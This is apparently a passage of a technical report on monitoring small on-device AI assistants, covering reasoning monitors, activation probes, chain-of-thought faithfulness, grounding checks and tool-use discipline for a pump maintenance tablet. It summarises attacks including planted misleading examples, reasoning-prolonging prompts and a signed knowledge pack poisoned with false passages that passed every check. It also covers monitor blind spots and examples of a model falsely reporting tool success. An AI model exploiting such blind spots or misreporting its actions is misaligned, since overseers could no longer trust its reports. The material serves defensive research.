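A 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to score steps in mathematics reached 68%. That model is much closer to the size a tablet can hold.

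The list of error types accounts for much of the success. Without it, Gemini's overall accuracy fell to 63%, and its accuracy on loops fell from 94% to 2%. Missing constraints remained hard even with the list, probably because a forgotten condition leaves no faulty sentence to identify. For example, if the manual gives a limit of 80 °C in normal use but 70 °C at high speed, a model that forgets the second condition can write steps that all look correct.

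Gemini raised two false alarms on 193 error-free mathematics solutions, a rate of 1.04%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. The researchers don't give a false-alarm rate for the other three monitors.

In another test, GPT-4o served as the monitor and interrupted models under attack. One attack, which planted misleading worked examples in the prompt, led DeepSeek-V3.2 to a wrong answer in 78% of attempts without the monitor and in none with it. Another attack kept an 8-billion-parameter model reasoning for more than 428 seconds, which the monitor cut to less than 4. In both cases the monitor ended the run, so the user avoided a wrong answer or a long wait but didn't get a right answer.

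In one case the monitor extended a run from 42 to 50 seconds. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small open model, fell into a loop without writing any blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step and reached its own length limit while quoting the repeated text. Cutting the text after a fixed number of tokens, even without a blank line, would avoid this.

### The cost of rereading the history

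Suppose the assistant writes 20 steps of 50 tokens each, or 1,000 tokens. The monitor reads 50 tokens at step 1, 100 at step 2 and 1,000 at step 20. In total, it reads 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 50 × 210 = 10,500 tokens. If the assistant writes 40 steps, the monitor reads 41,000 tokens.

A prefix cache removes most of this work. It stores the intermediate results for text that the monitor has already processed, so each check processes only the 50 new tokens. The total is then 1,000 tokens, plus the question and instructions once. The cache works only if each request begins with exactly the same text as the last one, so the developer has to put the fixed instructions first and add new steps at the end. The cache also takes up memory that the assistant may need.

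A prefix cache doesn't speed up the writing of the monitor's verdicts, which also takes time. If each verdict is 30 tokens long, writing 20 of them at 17 tokens a second takes 35 seconds, on top of the 59 seconds for the reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues ran the monitor in parallel with the model, which hides most of the delay if the two have separate hardware, but on a tablet they would have to share one chip. Their timings cover only runs under attack, where stopping early often saves time, so how much time monitoring adds to an ordinary question remains unknown.

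Memory is another obstacle, since a 20-billion-parameter monitor takes up about 12 GB at 4.8 bits per weight. A developer could use a smaller model and have it reply with a single word at each step, or run one check after the reasoning ends. The final check takes the least compute but can't stop the model partway through.

### Probes on the model's activations

Because a probe reuses the model's activations and generates no text, each check takes only a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for a new token. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, tried a probe on Gemma 4 E4B, which produces 2,560 numbers per token in each of its 42 layers. At every second reasoning step, their software averages one layer's numbers over the last ten tokens. A simple formula weights these averages and converts the result into a probability that the model is repeating itself, drifting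 off the subject or stuck. If the probability exceeds 0.55, the software adds a hint to the prompt.

The best of the four layers they tried gave an AUROC of 0.840, with no measurable delay. But the probe learned from only 35 examples, of which only 10 showed a problem. A standard approximation puts the uncertainty range for the AUROC at about 0.67 to 1, and choosing the best of four layers inflates the result. The labels came from prompting Gemma to judge its own steps, so the probe learned to predict those judgments. In a later round, only 3 of 32 examples showed a problem, too few for the researchers to calculate an AUROC.

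Khan and Khan then tested whether the hints helped on six tasks, with three runs per condition. Gemma rated its own reasoning 0.47 standard deviations higher on average when the probe was active. Most of that gain came from one task, a logical paradox, without which the average is 0.16. The researchers conclude that monitors like theirs help with open-ended tasks but not with structured ones, such as choosing a database. Their results for individual tasks don't support this. The average gain with the probe on the two structured tasks was about 0.37, but their summary table gives it as 0.

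They also tested two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and found no benefit on any task. The monitor was a language model instead of a probe, and they measured quality mainly by the length and completeness of the response. The result suggests that very small models make poor use of hints, but a probe might still detect when they are going wrong.

A larger study, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence for probes. The researchers trained probes on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probes use activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer will be harmful or, in mathematics, wrong. Repeating the prediction after every token produces a curve, which the researchers call a probe trajectory.

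Predictions from the latest token alone are erratic, moving by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the researchers pool all the tokens so far, taking either the average or the highest value of each number. The mean AUROC for predicting harmful answers was 0.72 with the latest token alone, 0.91 with averages and 0.93 with highest values. Language models that read the written reasoning scored between 0.66 and 0.88 on the same test. Chrabąszcz and colleagues had reported in their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML that averaging was little better than guessing. The later version covers seven models instead of four and reverses that finding, so a developer can reasonably try both methods.

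The curve's trend, its swings and how long it stays high provide further information. A second classifier using these features raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average where the basic probe was weakest, particularly on types of data it hadn't been trained on. The features added little or nothing where the probe already worked well.

Probes can also detect some problems that don't show in the reasoning text. In 3–12% of the samples, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. With an alarm threshold that flagged 5% of harmless answers, the probes caught about 40% of these cases.

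Such a probe can be trained without new labelled data. The researchers took existing texts labelled for harmfulness, inserted each into a fixed question asking the model whether the text was harmful, and trained the probe on the resulting activations. For one 14-billion-parameter model, this gave an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.972 for a probe trained on the model's own reasoning and answers. However, while large labelled collections of harmful text already exist, similar collections of wrong maintenance advice probably don't.

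### Rules for loops and lack of progress

A short program can detect the simplest loops. For example, Khan and Khan measured repetition by dividing the number of distinct words that two consecutive steps share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The result ranges from 0, when the steps have no words in common, to 1, when they use the same vocabulary.

For example, "check the bearing limit in the manual" and "check the limit in the manual again" share five of their seven distinct words, which gives a score of 0.71. But if the second step is "look up the maximum temperature again", the only shared word is "the", so the score is 1/11, or 0.09, although the model is still repeating itself. Legitimate work can score much higher. "Pump 1 reads 71, below the limit" and "Pump 2 reads 74, below the limit" share five of nine distinct words, or 0.56. A rule that requires high similarity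 over several steps in a row will raise fewer false alarms, but it will still miss a loop whose wording keeps changing.

Popular software for running agents uses similar rules. According to Khan and Khan, LangGraph stops an agent after a set number of steps, 25 by default, and OpenHands checks for five patterns of stagnation. A step limit guarantees that the run ends, but it also stops a long task that is going well.

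It is unclear how often small models loop in normal use. Khan and Khan cite a rate of about 30% on hard tasks for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but their reference is incomplete. In the mathematics solutions that Wang and colleagues examined, loops, drift and premature conclusions together made up less than 2% of the natural errors. The solutions came from a public collection, and some were from larger models. A step limit and a word count add almost no overhead, so a developer can include them without knowing the exact rate.

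Progress is harder to detect than repetition, because a model can keep writing new sentences without getting any closer to an answer. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a model to write its current best answer whenever that answer changes. To make the training data, they cut off the model's reasoning traces after each step, made it answer immediately, and inserted the answer into the trace with a marker wherever it had changed. A monitor can follow the trained model's progress by reading a short list of answers.

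The researchers trained two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, to mark the answers in their reasoning. The markers didn't harm performance on competition mathematics, where accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69.2% for one model and from 54.4% to 56.7% for the other. A monitor that read only the marked answers could cut up to half of the wasted reasoning. Stopping at a correct answer seems to carry little risk, since the models later abandoned a correct answer in fewer than 3% of traces. However, prompting alone did not produce the markers, so a developer has to be able to retrain the model.

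### How often monitors miss problems or raise false alarms

Wang and colleagues' results look much better than the balanced accuracy of 0.637 that Yeadon and colleagues found on hard physics. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Many of Wang and colleagues' examples were school mathematics problems or showed the effects of an attack, whereas checking the physics solutions required expert knowledge.

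Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested a wider range of monitors. They collected 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one good response and one in which the model broke a safety rule, gave in to a misleading cue or exploited a loophole in the task. Some of the responses included reasoning. They asked 22 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to identify the bad responses. Individual models missed from under 10% to about 70% of them, and the open-weight models generally missed more.

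Models that missed fewer problems tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking for quoted evidence helped monitors catch broken safety rules but also made them flag many more good responses. It did little to help them catch answers swayed by a misleading cue, which they often missed under either prompt. This matters for the maintenance assistant because a technician's mistaken guess is such a cue.

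Training can make a small monitor very good at recognizing a known fault, but developers shouldn't expect it to catch a new one. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025 on examples of insecure code. It then caught every insecure program in the test and wrongly flagged only 3% of the secure ones. But it missed 86% of the programs that exploited a loophole, compared with 49% before any training. When they trained the model on all the kinds of examples they had collected, it still missed 70% of the loophole cases.

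### When the reasoning omits what swayed the answer

All monitors that read text depend on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. Some researchers have argued that a model will do so whenever it has to work through a problem to reach its answer, because it needs somewhere to put the intermediate steps. A model that can answer immediately may write a justification afterwards.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, present evidence that this argument doesn't always hold. They found that a detail in the question can influence the answer without appearing among the model's written reasons, even when the model can rarely reach that answer without reasoning.

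The researchers gave models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, including Gemma 4 E4B, hard classification problems with many possible answers. They removed one detail from a problem and compared how often the model was right with and without it. If the detail raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, for example, at least a fifth of the correct answers depended on it. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly when forced to reply immediately. In the clearest failures, which involved an 8-billion-parameter model, at least about a fifth of the correct answers depended on a detail that the reasoning almost never used.

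Two of the details must have affected the answer mainly by influencing the course of the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention them as reasons. The researchers tested whether the model instead used the reasoning for the rest of the problem and added the effect of these details at the end. They left the details out of the question until the model had settled on an answer. Adding them at that point had only 7% and 14% of their full effect.

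Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when a model has to devote a long, unbroken stretch of reasoning to what the monitor is looking for, but they haven't tested this. The problems they used were also harmless, so the results don't show how often a model would hide something dangerous.

Even these experiments can't establish whether a particular trace is faithful. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so its answer may change after someone removes a detail only because the new run sampled different tokens. Two runs could produce identical text with the detail present, yet only one might change its answer when the detail is removed. Researchers can estimate how often a detail matters over many runs, but they can't tell which individual answers it determined.

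The same method could show whether technicians' remarks sway the maintenance assistant. Suppose the developer runs one question 1,000 times with a remark and 1,000 times without it, at 1,000 tokens per run. A device that generates 17 tokens a second would need about 33 hours for these runs, so the developer would have to do them on a faster machine before the tablet goes out to the pump.

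## Grounding: whether the evidence supports the answer

Grounding is how well the retrieved evidence supports an answer. When an assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, the trace includes the passages that the answer is supposed to rest on, so a monitor can compare the answer with them. A monitor that judges reasoning often has no such reliable reference. Grounding is easy to confuse with several related properties, and a check that works well for one of them can be useless for another.

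### Five questions about a passage and an answer

Suppose the technician asks for the temperature limit of the bearing on pump 3, and the software retrieves a passage from the manual. A reviewer could ask five questions about the result:

- Relevance: is the passage on the topic? A passage about repainting the pump's housing is not.
- Answerability: does the passage contain the answer? A passage on how to measure the bearing's temperature is relevant, but it doesn't include the limit.
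- Support: does the passage entail the claim, so that anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim too? Suppose the passage gives 80 °C for normal running and 90 °C for the first hour after a cold start. If the model reports a normal limit of 90 °C, the passage contains the answer but doesn't support the claim.
- Use: did the passage influence the answer? The passage may give 80 °C and the model may answer 80 °C, although it would have given the same answer if the passage had given 70 °C.
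- Truth: is the claim true? The manual gives 80 °C and the model repeats it, but a mechanic has since fitted a bearing with a limit of 70 °C.

In the strict sense, an answer is grounded if the evidence supports it. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the detector's task as finding the parts of an answer that the request and the supplied context don't support. Other definitions are looser. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes hallucinations as outputs that are nonsensical, factually wrong or inconsistent with the evidence, so the term covers both factual errors and failures of support.

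An answer can be correct but unsupported when the model draws on memory. Suppose the technician asks how tight the bolts on the bearing cover should be, and none of the retrieved passages gives a figure. The model still gives the correct figure, 45 newton metres, because its training data included the manufacturer's service bulletin. A good support check should flag this answer, which has no support in the manual, because nobody reading the trace could tell whether the model had recalled the figure or made it up. The developer then has to decide whether to withhold such answers or show them with a warning that the figure is not in the manual.

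A monitor can judge relevance, answerability and support from the text in the trace. Whether the model used a passage is harder to judge, as faithfulness is, because it depends on what the model would have done with a different passage. A citation doesn't prove use, because a model can cite a passage it didn't need. To investigate use, a developer can change the passage and run the model again, or look at the model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes two methods, ReDeEP and LUMINA, that use a model's internals to estimate how much an answer draws on the retrieved text and how much on recalled knowledge. The accuracy figures for both methods concern how well they detect unsupported answers, so they don't show how well the methods measure use. To judge whether an answer is true, a monitor needs information from outside the trace.

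### Five checks in the order they run

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried five checks on a Raspberry Pi 5. The first, the retrieval-score gate, runs before the model writes anything. The search software represents the meaning of the question and of each passage as a list of numbers, called a vector. It scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the passage's vector and the question's. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. If no passage reaches a threshold score, the assistant abstains.

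The gate tests only relevance. If the technician asks for the bearing's limit at high speed and the manual gives only the limit at normal speed, the passage will score well even though it doesn't contain the answer.

The next check is the model's own abstention. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from the numbered passages and cite one of them, or otherwise to reply with the single word "unanswerable". This adds almost no computation because the model has to read the passages anyway, but it depends on how well the model judges whether they answer the question.

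A deterministic output validator then checks the form of the reply, but it can't check whether the answer is right. It is a few lines of ordinary code that always give the same verdict on the same text. In the Raspberry Pi study, its only function was to treat a reply with a citation marker and no answer text as an abstention.

The span check searches the retrieved passages for the exact words of the answer, ignoring trivial differences in form. An answer of "80 °C" passes if a passage contains "80 °C", but a correct paraphrase such as "eighty degrees" fails.

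The last of the five checks is the only one that tries to test directly whether the evidence supports the answer. It uses a small classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another. The classifier needs a statement to test, so the software first combines the question and the answer, turning "What is Warsaw's symbol?" and "the mermaid" into "Warsaw's symbol is the mermaid", for example. The classifier then estimates the probability that each retrieved passage entails this statement, and the monitor withholds the answer if the highest probability is too low.

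### Choosing a threshold for the gate

A gate with a badly chosen threshold could block half of the answerable questions. Split conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that blocks a known share of them. The developer collects n answerable questions and records the best retrieval score for each. If the developer will accept blocking a share α of answerable questions, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

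With 50 calibration questions and an accepted loss of 10%, α(n + 1) is 0.1 × 51 = 5.1, so k is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-smallest score. If a new answerable question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with the other 50. The gate blocks the question only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. At least 90% of answerable questions should therefore pass, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how poor the search software is. With fewer than nine calibration questions, k is zero and the gate can't block anything.

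The guarantee covers only how many answerable questions get through. It would hold even if the model answered every question wrongly, and it places no limit on how many unanswerable questions get through.

Even the guarantee about answerable questions holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis repeated the procedure on 2,000 random halves of their data and tested each threshold on the other half. On average, 91% of answerable questions passed, but only 61% of the thresholds let through 90% or more, and the worst 2.5% let through 77% or less. Some of this variation comes from the small test halves, which had about 50 answerable questions each. Still, a developer has only one calibration set, so it would be sensible to collect more than 50 questions.

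The mathematics also assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions. A new edition of the manual, or a technician who words questions differently, can break that assumption, and the developer would then need to recalibrate the gate.

### The Raspberry Pi study

For their test, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. They loaded 950 passages from 28 articles onto the Pi, left out seven other articles, and cut off the software's access to the network. They then asked 300 questions in three groups of 100:

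- Answerable questions had an answer in one of the passages.
- Unanswerable questions were on the passages' topics but had no answer in the passage they were written for. The people who wrote them intended them to mislead a model.
- Out-of-corpus questions were about the seven missing articles.

The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5 (2024), quantized to 4 bits. Each received the three best passages for every question, and the 3-billion-parameter model also ran with one passage and with five. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Every answer to an unanswerable or out-of-corpus question counted as wrong and so added to the risk.

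| Model and number of passages | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined by the model alone | Declined with validator and gate | Risk, model alone | Risk with validator | Risk with validator and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, three passages | 27% | 47% | 89% | 81% | 46% | 43% |
| 3 billion, one passage | 45% | 80% | 84% | 44% | 44% | 42% |
| 3 billion, three passages | 75% | 66% | 72% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
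| 3 billion, five passages | 52% | 68% | 75% | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| 7 billion, three passages | 75% | 71% | 84% | 36% | 29% | 24% |

The gate separated answerable from out-of-corpus questions with an AUROC of 0.97, but the AUROC was only 0.68 for unanswerable questions on the passages' own topics. These were harder to separate because their best scores averaged 0.56, close to the 0.60 for answerable questions, while out-of-corpus questions averaged 0.44. With calibrated thresholds, the gate rejected 88% of out-of-corpus questions and 28% of unanswerable ones. The 0.97 comes from one choice of seven articles, so another set of missing topics could give a different figure.

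The gate's best result is also less useful than it looks, because the models declined 91–99% of the out-of-corpus questions on their own. When added to the other checks, the gate mainly reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions, but it also blocked some good answers. For the 3-billion-parameter model with three passages, it stopped answers to six more unanswerable questions out of 100 but removed eight correct answers, a trade-off that a technician might not accept.

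The validator lowers the smallest model's risk from 81% to 46% by turning empty replies into abstentions, but the number of wrong statements stays at 23. Of the 300 questions, the model answered 27 correctly and 23 wrongly, declined 160, and replied to the other 90 with a citation marker and no text. The risk is (23 + 90)/140, or 81%, if the empty replies count as wrong answers, and 23/50, or 46%, if they count as abstentions. The validator is still worth having, because a clear "no answer found" is more useful to a technician than a bare "[2]".

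### Why wrong answers pass the span check

For the 7-billion-parameter model, 96% of correct answers appeared word for word in a retrieved passage, as did 22 of its 23 answers (96%) to unanswerable questions. Checking for a word-for-word match therefore couldn't separate the two groups.

A span check tests only whether the answer's words occur in the passage, so it can pass an answer that doesn't fit the question. Models that answer from passages tend to copy from them, and their usual mistake is to copy the wrong text. If the technician asks for the bearing's temperature limit at high speed and the model copies the limit for normal speed, the check passes "80 °C" because it appears in the manual.

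The check also rejects many correct answers from a wordier model. The 3-billion-parameter model typically replied with 12 tokens, compared with two for the larger model, and only 43% of its correct answers matched a passage exactly.

Some of the 22 matching answers may have been correct. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis didn't check whether a question that was unanswerable from its original passage had an answer elsewhere among the 950.

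### The weak entailment check

The entailment classifier was meant to catch what the span check misses, but it did little better. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the model and the number of passages. About a tenth of the correct answers received an entailment probability below 0.001, so keeping 90% of correct answers required a threshold close to zero, which blocks very little. For the 3-billion-parameter model with three passages, adding the classifier to the other checks blocked answers to five more unanswerable questions, but also blocked five more correct answers.

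This was not a fair test of entailment checking in general, because the rules that turned questions and answers into statements failed for 26–35% of the answers, and the software then fell back on a clumsy template. Some of the other statements were ungrammatical. A larger classifier with better rewriting might do much better, but it would take longer.

In a follow-up study, *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) found a different weakness when they used another small entailment classifier to detect updates that quietly changed a fact in existing text. Its AUROC was 0.18, far worse than guessing, because it treated a near-copy with one changed fact as entailed by the original. If the assistant repeats the manual's sentence but writes 90 °C instead of 80 °C, such a classifier may well accept it.

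The same study tested a more direct check of answerability. It uses a small model trained to mark the answer in a passage or indicate that there is none, and compares the model's scores for the two outcomes. On SQuAD, this check separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.86, while two relevance scores reached 0.69 and 0.63. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the check fell to 0.70 and the relevance scores rose to 0.76 and 0.83. The answer-marking model was trained on SQuAD, and the relevance scorer that reached 0.83 was trained on MS MARCO, so either could lose its lead on other text, such as a pump manual.

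The best check may depend on the assistant's model as well as on the documents. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models from 2024, both quantized to 4 bits. The models answered trivia questions without any passages, so the detectors tested for wrong answers rather than for grounding. From one model to the other, the top detector fell to third and the bottom one rose to first. But the models got only 12 and 5 of 200 questions right, so these differences could easily be chance. The result is a reason to test a check on the model that will use it, but it doesn't support any particular check.

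### Time, energy and memory

| Model and number of passages | Median time per question | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, three passages | 10 s | 77 J |
| 3 billion, one passage | 8 s | 62 J |
| 3 billion, three passages | 22 s | 174 J |
| 3 billion, five passages | 36 s | 286 J |
| 7 billion, three passages | 50 s | 399 J |

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used the Pi's own sensors to estimate its energy use. The board drew about 8 watts whichever model it ran. A 30-watt-hour tablet battery holds 108,000 joules, which would be enough for about 620 questions at 174 joules each if the battery powered nothing else.

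With three or more passages, the models spent 89–95% of their time processing the prompt rather than writing the answer. Extra passages therefore slow the response, and they can also make the answers worse. Going from three passages to five didn't make the software any more likely to find the right passage, but the 3-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers fell from 75% to 52%, perhaps because the extra text interfered with answering.

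In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis shortened the evidence to the three most relevant sentences. This reduced the time from 25.1 seconds to 8.6, but correct answers fell from 75% to 44%. The model declined to answer much more often, even though 96% of the shortened texts still contained the reference answer.

The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models both got 75% correct, but they disagreed on 32 of the 100 questions, so with a sample this small, either could be better. The larger model gave much shorter answers and had lower risk, but it took more than twice as long and used 8.7 GiB of memory after its first question, compared with 3.8 GiB for the smaller model.

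Most of the checks take little time by comparison. The gate uses scores the search has already produced, and embedding the question and searching take about 0.7 seconds in total. A rejected question therefore takes less than a second instead of 22, which may be the best reason to have a gate. The validator and the span check need no language model. The entailment classifier took a median of 2.1 to 2.4 seconds per answer with three passages, which added about a tenth to the time for the 3-billion-parameter model.

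### Small models trained to find unsupported text

The entailment classifier on the Pi was a general-purpose model. Small models that other researchers trained specifically to compare an answer with its sources perform much better. Most of these researchers use RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 responses from six language models in which people marked every unsupported passage. The responses answer questions, summarize news or turn data about businesses into text. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, GPT-4 added unsupported content to 9.3% of its responses in this collection, and weaker models did so in more than half of theirs. The six models date from around 2023, and current ones probably make fewer and subtler errors.

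LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) takes the passages, the question and the answer together as input and estimates whether the passages support each token of the answer. It joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a marked span. On the tablet, it could underline "90 °C" in an otherwise correct sentence, which would be more useful than a warning about the whole answer.

The detector comes in two sizes, with 150 million and 396 million parameters. On whole responses, they reached F1 scores of 76% and 79%, which reflect both false alarms and missed errors. About 35% of the test responses contained unsupported text, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored about 52%. On question answering, the task closest to the maintenance assistant's, the larger version scored only 70%. A third of its alarms there were false, and it missed a quarter of the answers with unsupported text.

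The larger detector's results across all tasks imply that it flags about 10% of good responses. If 20 of 1,000 answers were unsupported, it would catch about 16 of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

Several groups have since built on this design:

- *TinyLettuce* (2025) presents versions with 17 to 68 million parameters and claims that they run in real time on an ordinary processor. The smallest scored 91% on artificial test data. On more realistic data the gap to the original is small: the model card, KRLabsOrg's *TinyLettuce (Ettin-68M)*, gives 75.0% for the largest of them and 76.1% for the smaller LettuceDetect.
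- Kovács and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter successor that also covers program code, the output of tools and structured documents. It raised the score on RAGTruth to 82%. Most of the labels come from errors that another model inserted on purpose, and natural errors may look different.
- *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) applies the same design to Turkish, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Icelandic and Danish to the seven languages that LettuceDetect already supported.

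These detectors don't transfer well to unfamiliar material. When Kovács and colleagues tested existing checkers on answers containing program code, a 7-billion-parameter checker flagged every bad answer, but only half of the answers it flagged were bad. Half of all the answers were bad, so it would have done equally well by flagging everything. A maintenance manual full of part numbers and torque tables is also quite different from news and business reviews.

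Rathmayr and colleagues put a probe on a second language model, which they call an observer. The observer reads the passages, the question and the finished answer without generating text, and the probe classifies the answer from the observer's activations. With a 3-billion-parameter observer from 2024, the probe's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.879, compared with 0.864 for the larger LettuceDetect on the same responses. Combining the two gave 0.915.

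Asking the same observer whether any of the answer was unsupported gave only 0.661. The activations apparently contain information about grounding that is missing from the model's reply. A developer who has the model's weights is therefore likely to get better results from a probe than from asking the model whether the answer is supported.

This approach would be harder on a local device. Rathmayr and colleagues ran the observer at 16 bits per weight, which takes about 6 GB for 3 billion parameters, and they didn't test the finished probes on quantized models. When they accidentally trained and tested at different precisions, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A developer would probably have to train the probe on the exact quantized model that runs on the tablet.

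Speed is uncertain too. The published timings for LettuceDetect and the probes come from graphics cards, mostly an A100 server card. There, the 3-billion-parameter observer needed 60 milliseconds per response. On the Raspberry Pi, a model of that size processed its prompts at 28 tokens a second, and the average RAGTruth example is about 800 tokens long, so the same check could take nearly half a minute. If the assistant's own model served as the observer, it could reuse its stored computation for the passages and process only the answer, but the developer would have to train the probe on that setup.

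TinyLettuce is a more plausible fit, though a check that runs in "real time" on a desktop processor may not do so on a tablet. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) benchmarked five methods on standard processors and found that none was best overall and that summaries were the hardest to check. The entailment classifier's 2.1 to 2.4 seconds is still the most useful timing for planning a local device because it was measured on an actual edge board, but that classifier hardly worked as a check.

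Waiting for the whole answer also has a drawback, because the user may already be reading it. *LettucePrevent* is a 68-million-parameter detector that checks the answer as the model writes it. Half-finished sentences are evidently much harder to judge. When tested this way, LettucePrevent reached an F1 score of only 39%, compared with 36% for the smaller LettuceDetect and 29% for the largest TinyLettuce.

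The same toolkit includes a much simpler rule that rejects any number in the answer that doesn't appear in the context. This would suit the maintenance assistant well, since most of its important claims are numbers. The rule would catch the torque of 45 newton metres with very little computation. Like the span check, it would miss the error of giving the cold-start limit of 90 °C as the normal limit, because 90 appears in the manual. It would also reject a correct statement that the bearing is 6 °C over its limit, because 6 comes from a subtraction and isn't in the manual. The developer could allow for simple arithmetic, but would also have to count the sensor's reading as part of the context.

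### When the evidence itself is false

Even a perfect support check would pass a false answer if the manual supported it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested the extent of this problem by giving their system false evidence.

Devices with little or no connection receive new documents in bundles, which the researchers call knowledge packs. A pack contains the passages, their vectors and a list of file hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The publisher signs the list with a secret key. Preparing a pack on the device would be slow, since the Pi took nearly 29 minutes to compute the vectors for 950 passages. Checking a signature and the hashes took about 4.4 milliseconds.

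A valid signature shows who published a pack and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the pack is current. When the researchers tried nine kinds of bad update, signature and hash checks alone accepted six, including an old pack, an expired one and one signed with a key that the publisher had withdrawn. On the maintenance tablet, an old pack could bring back the bearing's former limit of 80 °C. A stricter check also looked at the version number, the expiry date, the status of the key and the pack's compatibility with the search software. It rejected all nine updates and took almost the same time.

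Neither check can detect false content that the publisher has signed. To show this, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each one they wrote five short passages that restated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950, signed the new pack with the publisher's current key and asked the questions again.

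The number of correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. Thirteen of the 14 planted answers passed the gate, the span check and the entailment check. The other failed the span check.

The checks accepted the false answers because they worked as designed. The false passages restated the questions, so their retrieval scores averaged 0.80, above both the threshold of 0.50 and the average of 0.60 for genuine evidence. The span check found the planted answers because they appeared in the passages. The passages also entailed the answers, and the entailment classifier gave them an average probability of 0.92, although it had performed poorly on many correct answers to ordinary questions.

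In this attack, false passages filled an average of 2.9 of the three places in the prompt, so the model received almost no genuine evidence. The passages followed a template that a careful editor might have noticed, and the experiment doesn't show how few of them an attacker would need. But a false answer doesn't require an attacker. If the publisher misprints the bearing's limit as 90 °C, the assistant will retrieve the right page, copy the number exactly and pass every check.

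Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that publishers have to verify that the content is true before they sign it, by reviewing it, recording where it came from and testing it against attacks. The device can still limit the damage afterwards if its trace records the pack's version and the cited passage for each answer. Once someone finds the misprint, the operator can look up every answer that relied on it and send someone to check those pumps.

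## Tool discipline: whether the model made the right calls and reported them truly

Tool discipline means calling the right tool with correct arguments, staying within permissions, and accurately reporting what the tool returned. It matters because a wrong work order can send a crew to a pump before anyone has reread the assistant's answer, while a wrong sentence on the tablet's screen does no harm until someone acts on it.

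No standard defines "tool discipline". Gurram (2026) comes close to defining it in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, which checks four things about each run: which tools the model called, with which arguments, what state this left the system in, and whether the values in the answer came from the right tool results. On a device that acts by itself, it also matters whether the model had permission, whether the software executed the call, and whether the model stopped when the job was done.

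| Part of tool discipline | A failure when the technician asks about pump 3 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right tool, or none | The technician only asks for the temperature limit, and the model creates a work order. |
| Well-formed arguments | The model writes "pump three" where the tool needs a number. |
| Correct arguments | The model orders work on pump 2. |
| Permission | The model marks the order as an emergency, which only a supervisor may do. |
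| Execution | The model writes that it has created an order but never calls the tool. |
| True report | The order system returns an error, and the model reports success. |
| Stopping | The model overlooks the confirmation and creates the same order three times. |

Sometimes the model should make no tool calls. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), a benchmark based on a working home-automation system, includes requests for devices that don't exist. Some use a plausible name for an absent device, and others name a device that exists only at the system's other site. In both cases, the correct output is an empty list of calls. The maintenance assistant would face the same situation if a technician asked for an order on pump 7 at a station with six pumps.

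### A valid call for the wrong pump

Suppose the technician asks for an inspection of the bearing on pump 3, and the model writes this call:

`{"tool": "create_work_order", "pump": 2, "task": "inspect bearing", "priority": "normal"}`

The call has every field the tool needs, and pump 2 exists. The technician may order inspections on any pump at the station, so the call is permitted. The order system accepts the call and returns order number 4417, and the assistant truthfully reports that it created order 4417 for a bearing inspection. A crew then inspects a healthy pump while pump 3 keeps overheating.

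| Check | What the software compares | Would it catch this order? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The call with the tool's list of fields and allowed values | No |
| Permission rules | The call with a list of what the model may do | Only if a rule compares the pump with the question |
| Comparison with logged results | The values in the answer with those that the tools returned | Only if the answer says "pump 3" |
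| State verification | The order system's records with what the answer claims | Only if the answer says "pump 3" |
| Signed receipts | The calls that the answer claims with signed records of executed calls | Only if the answer says "pump 3" |

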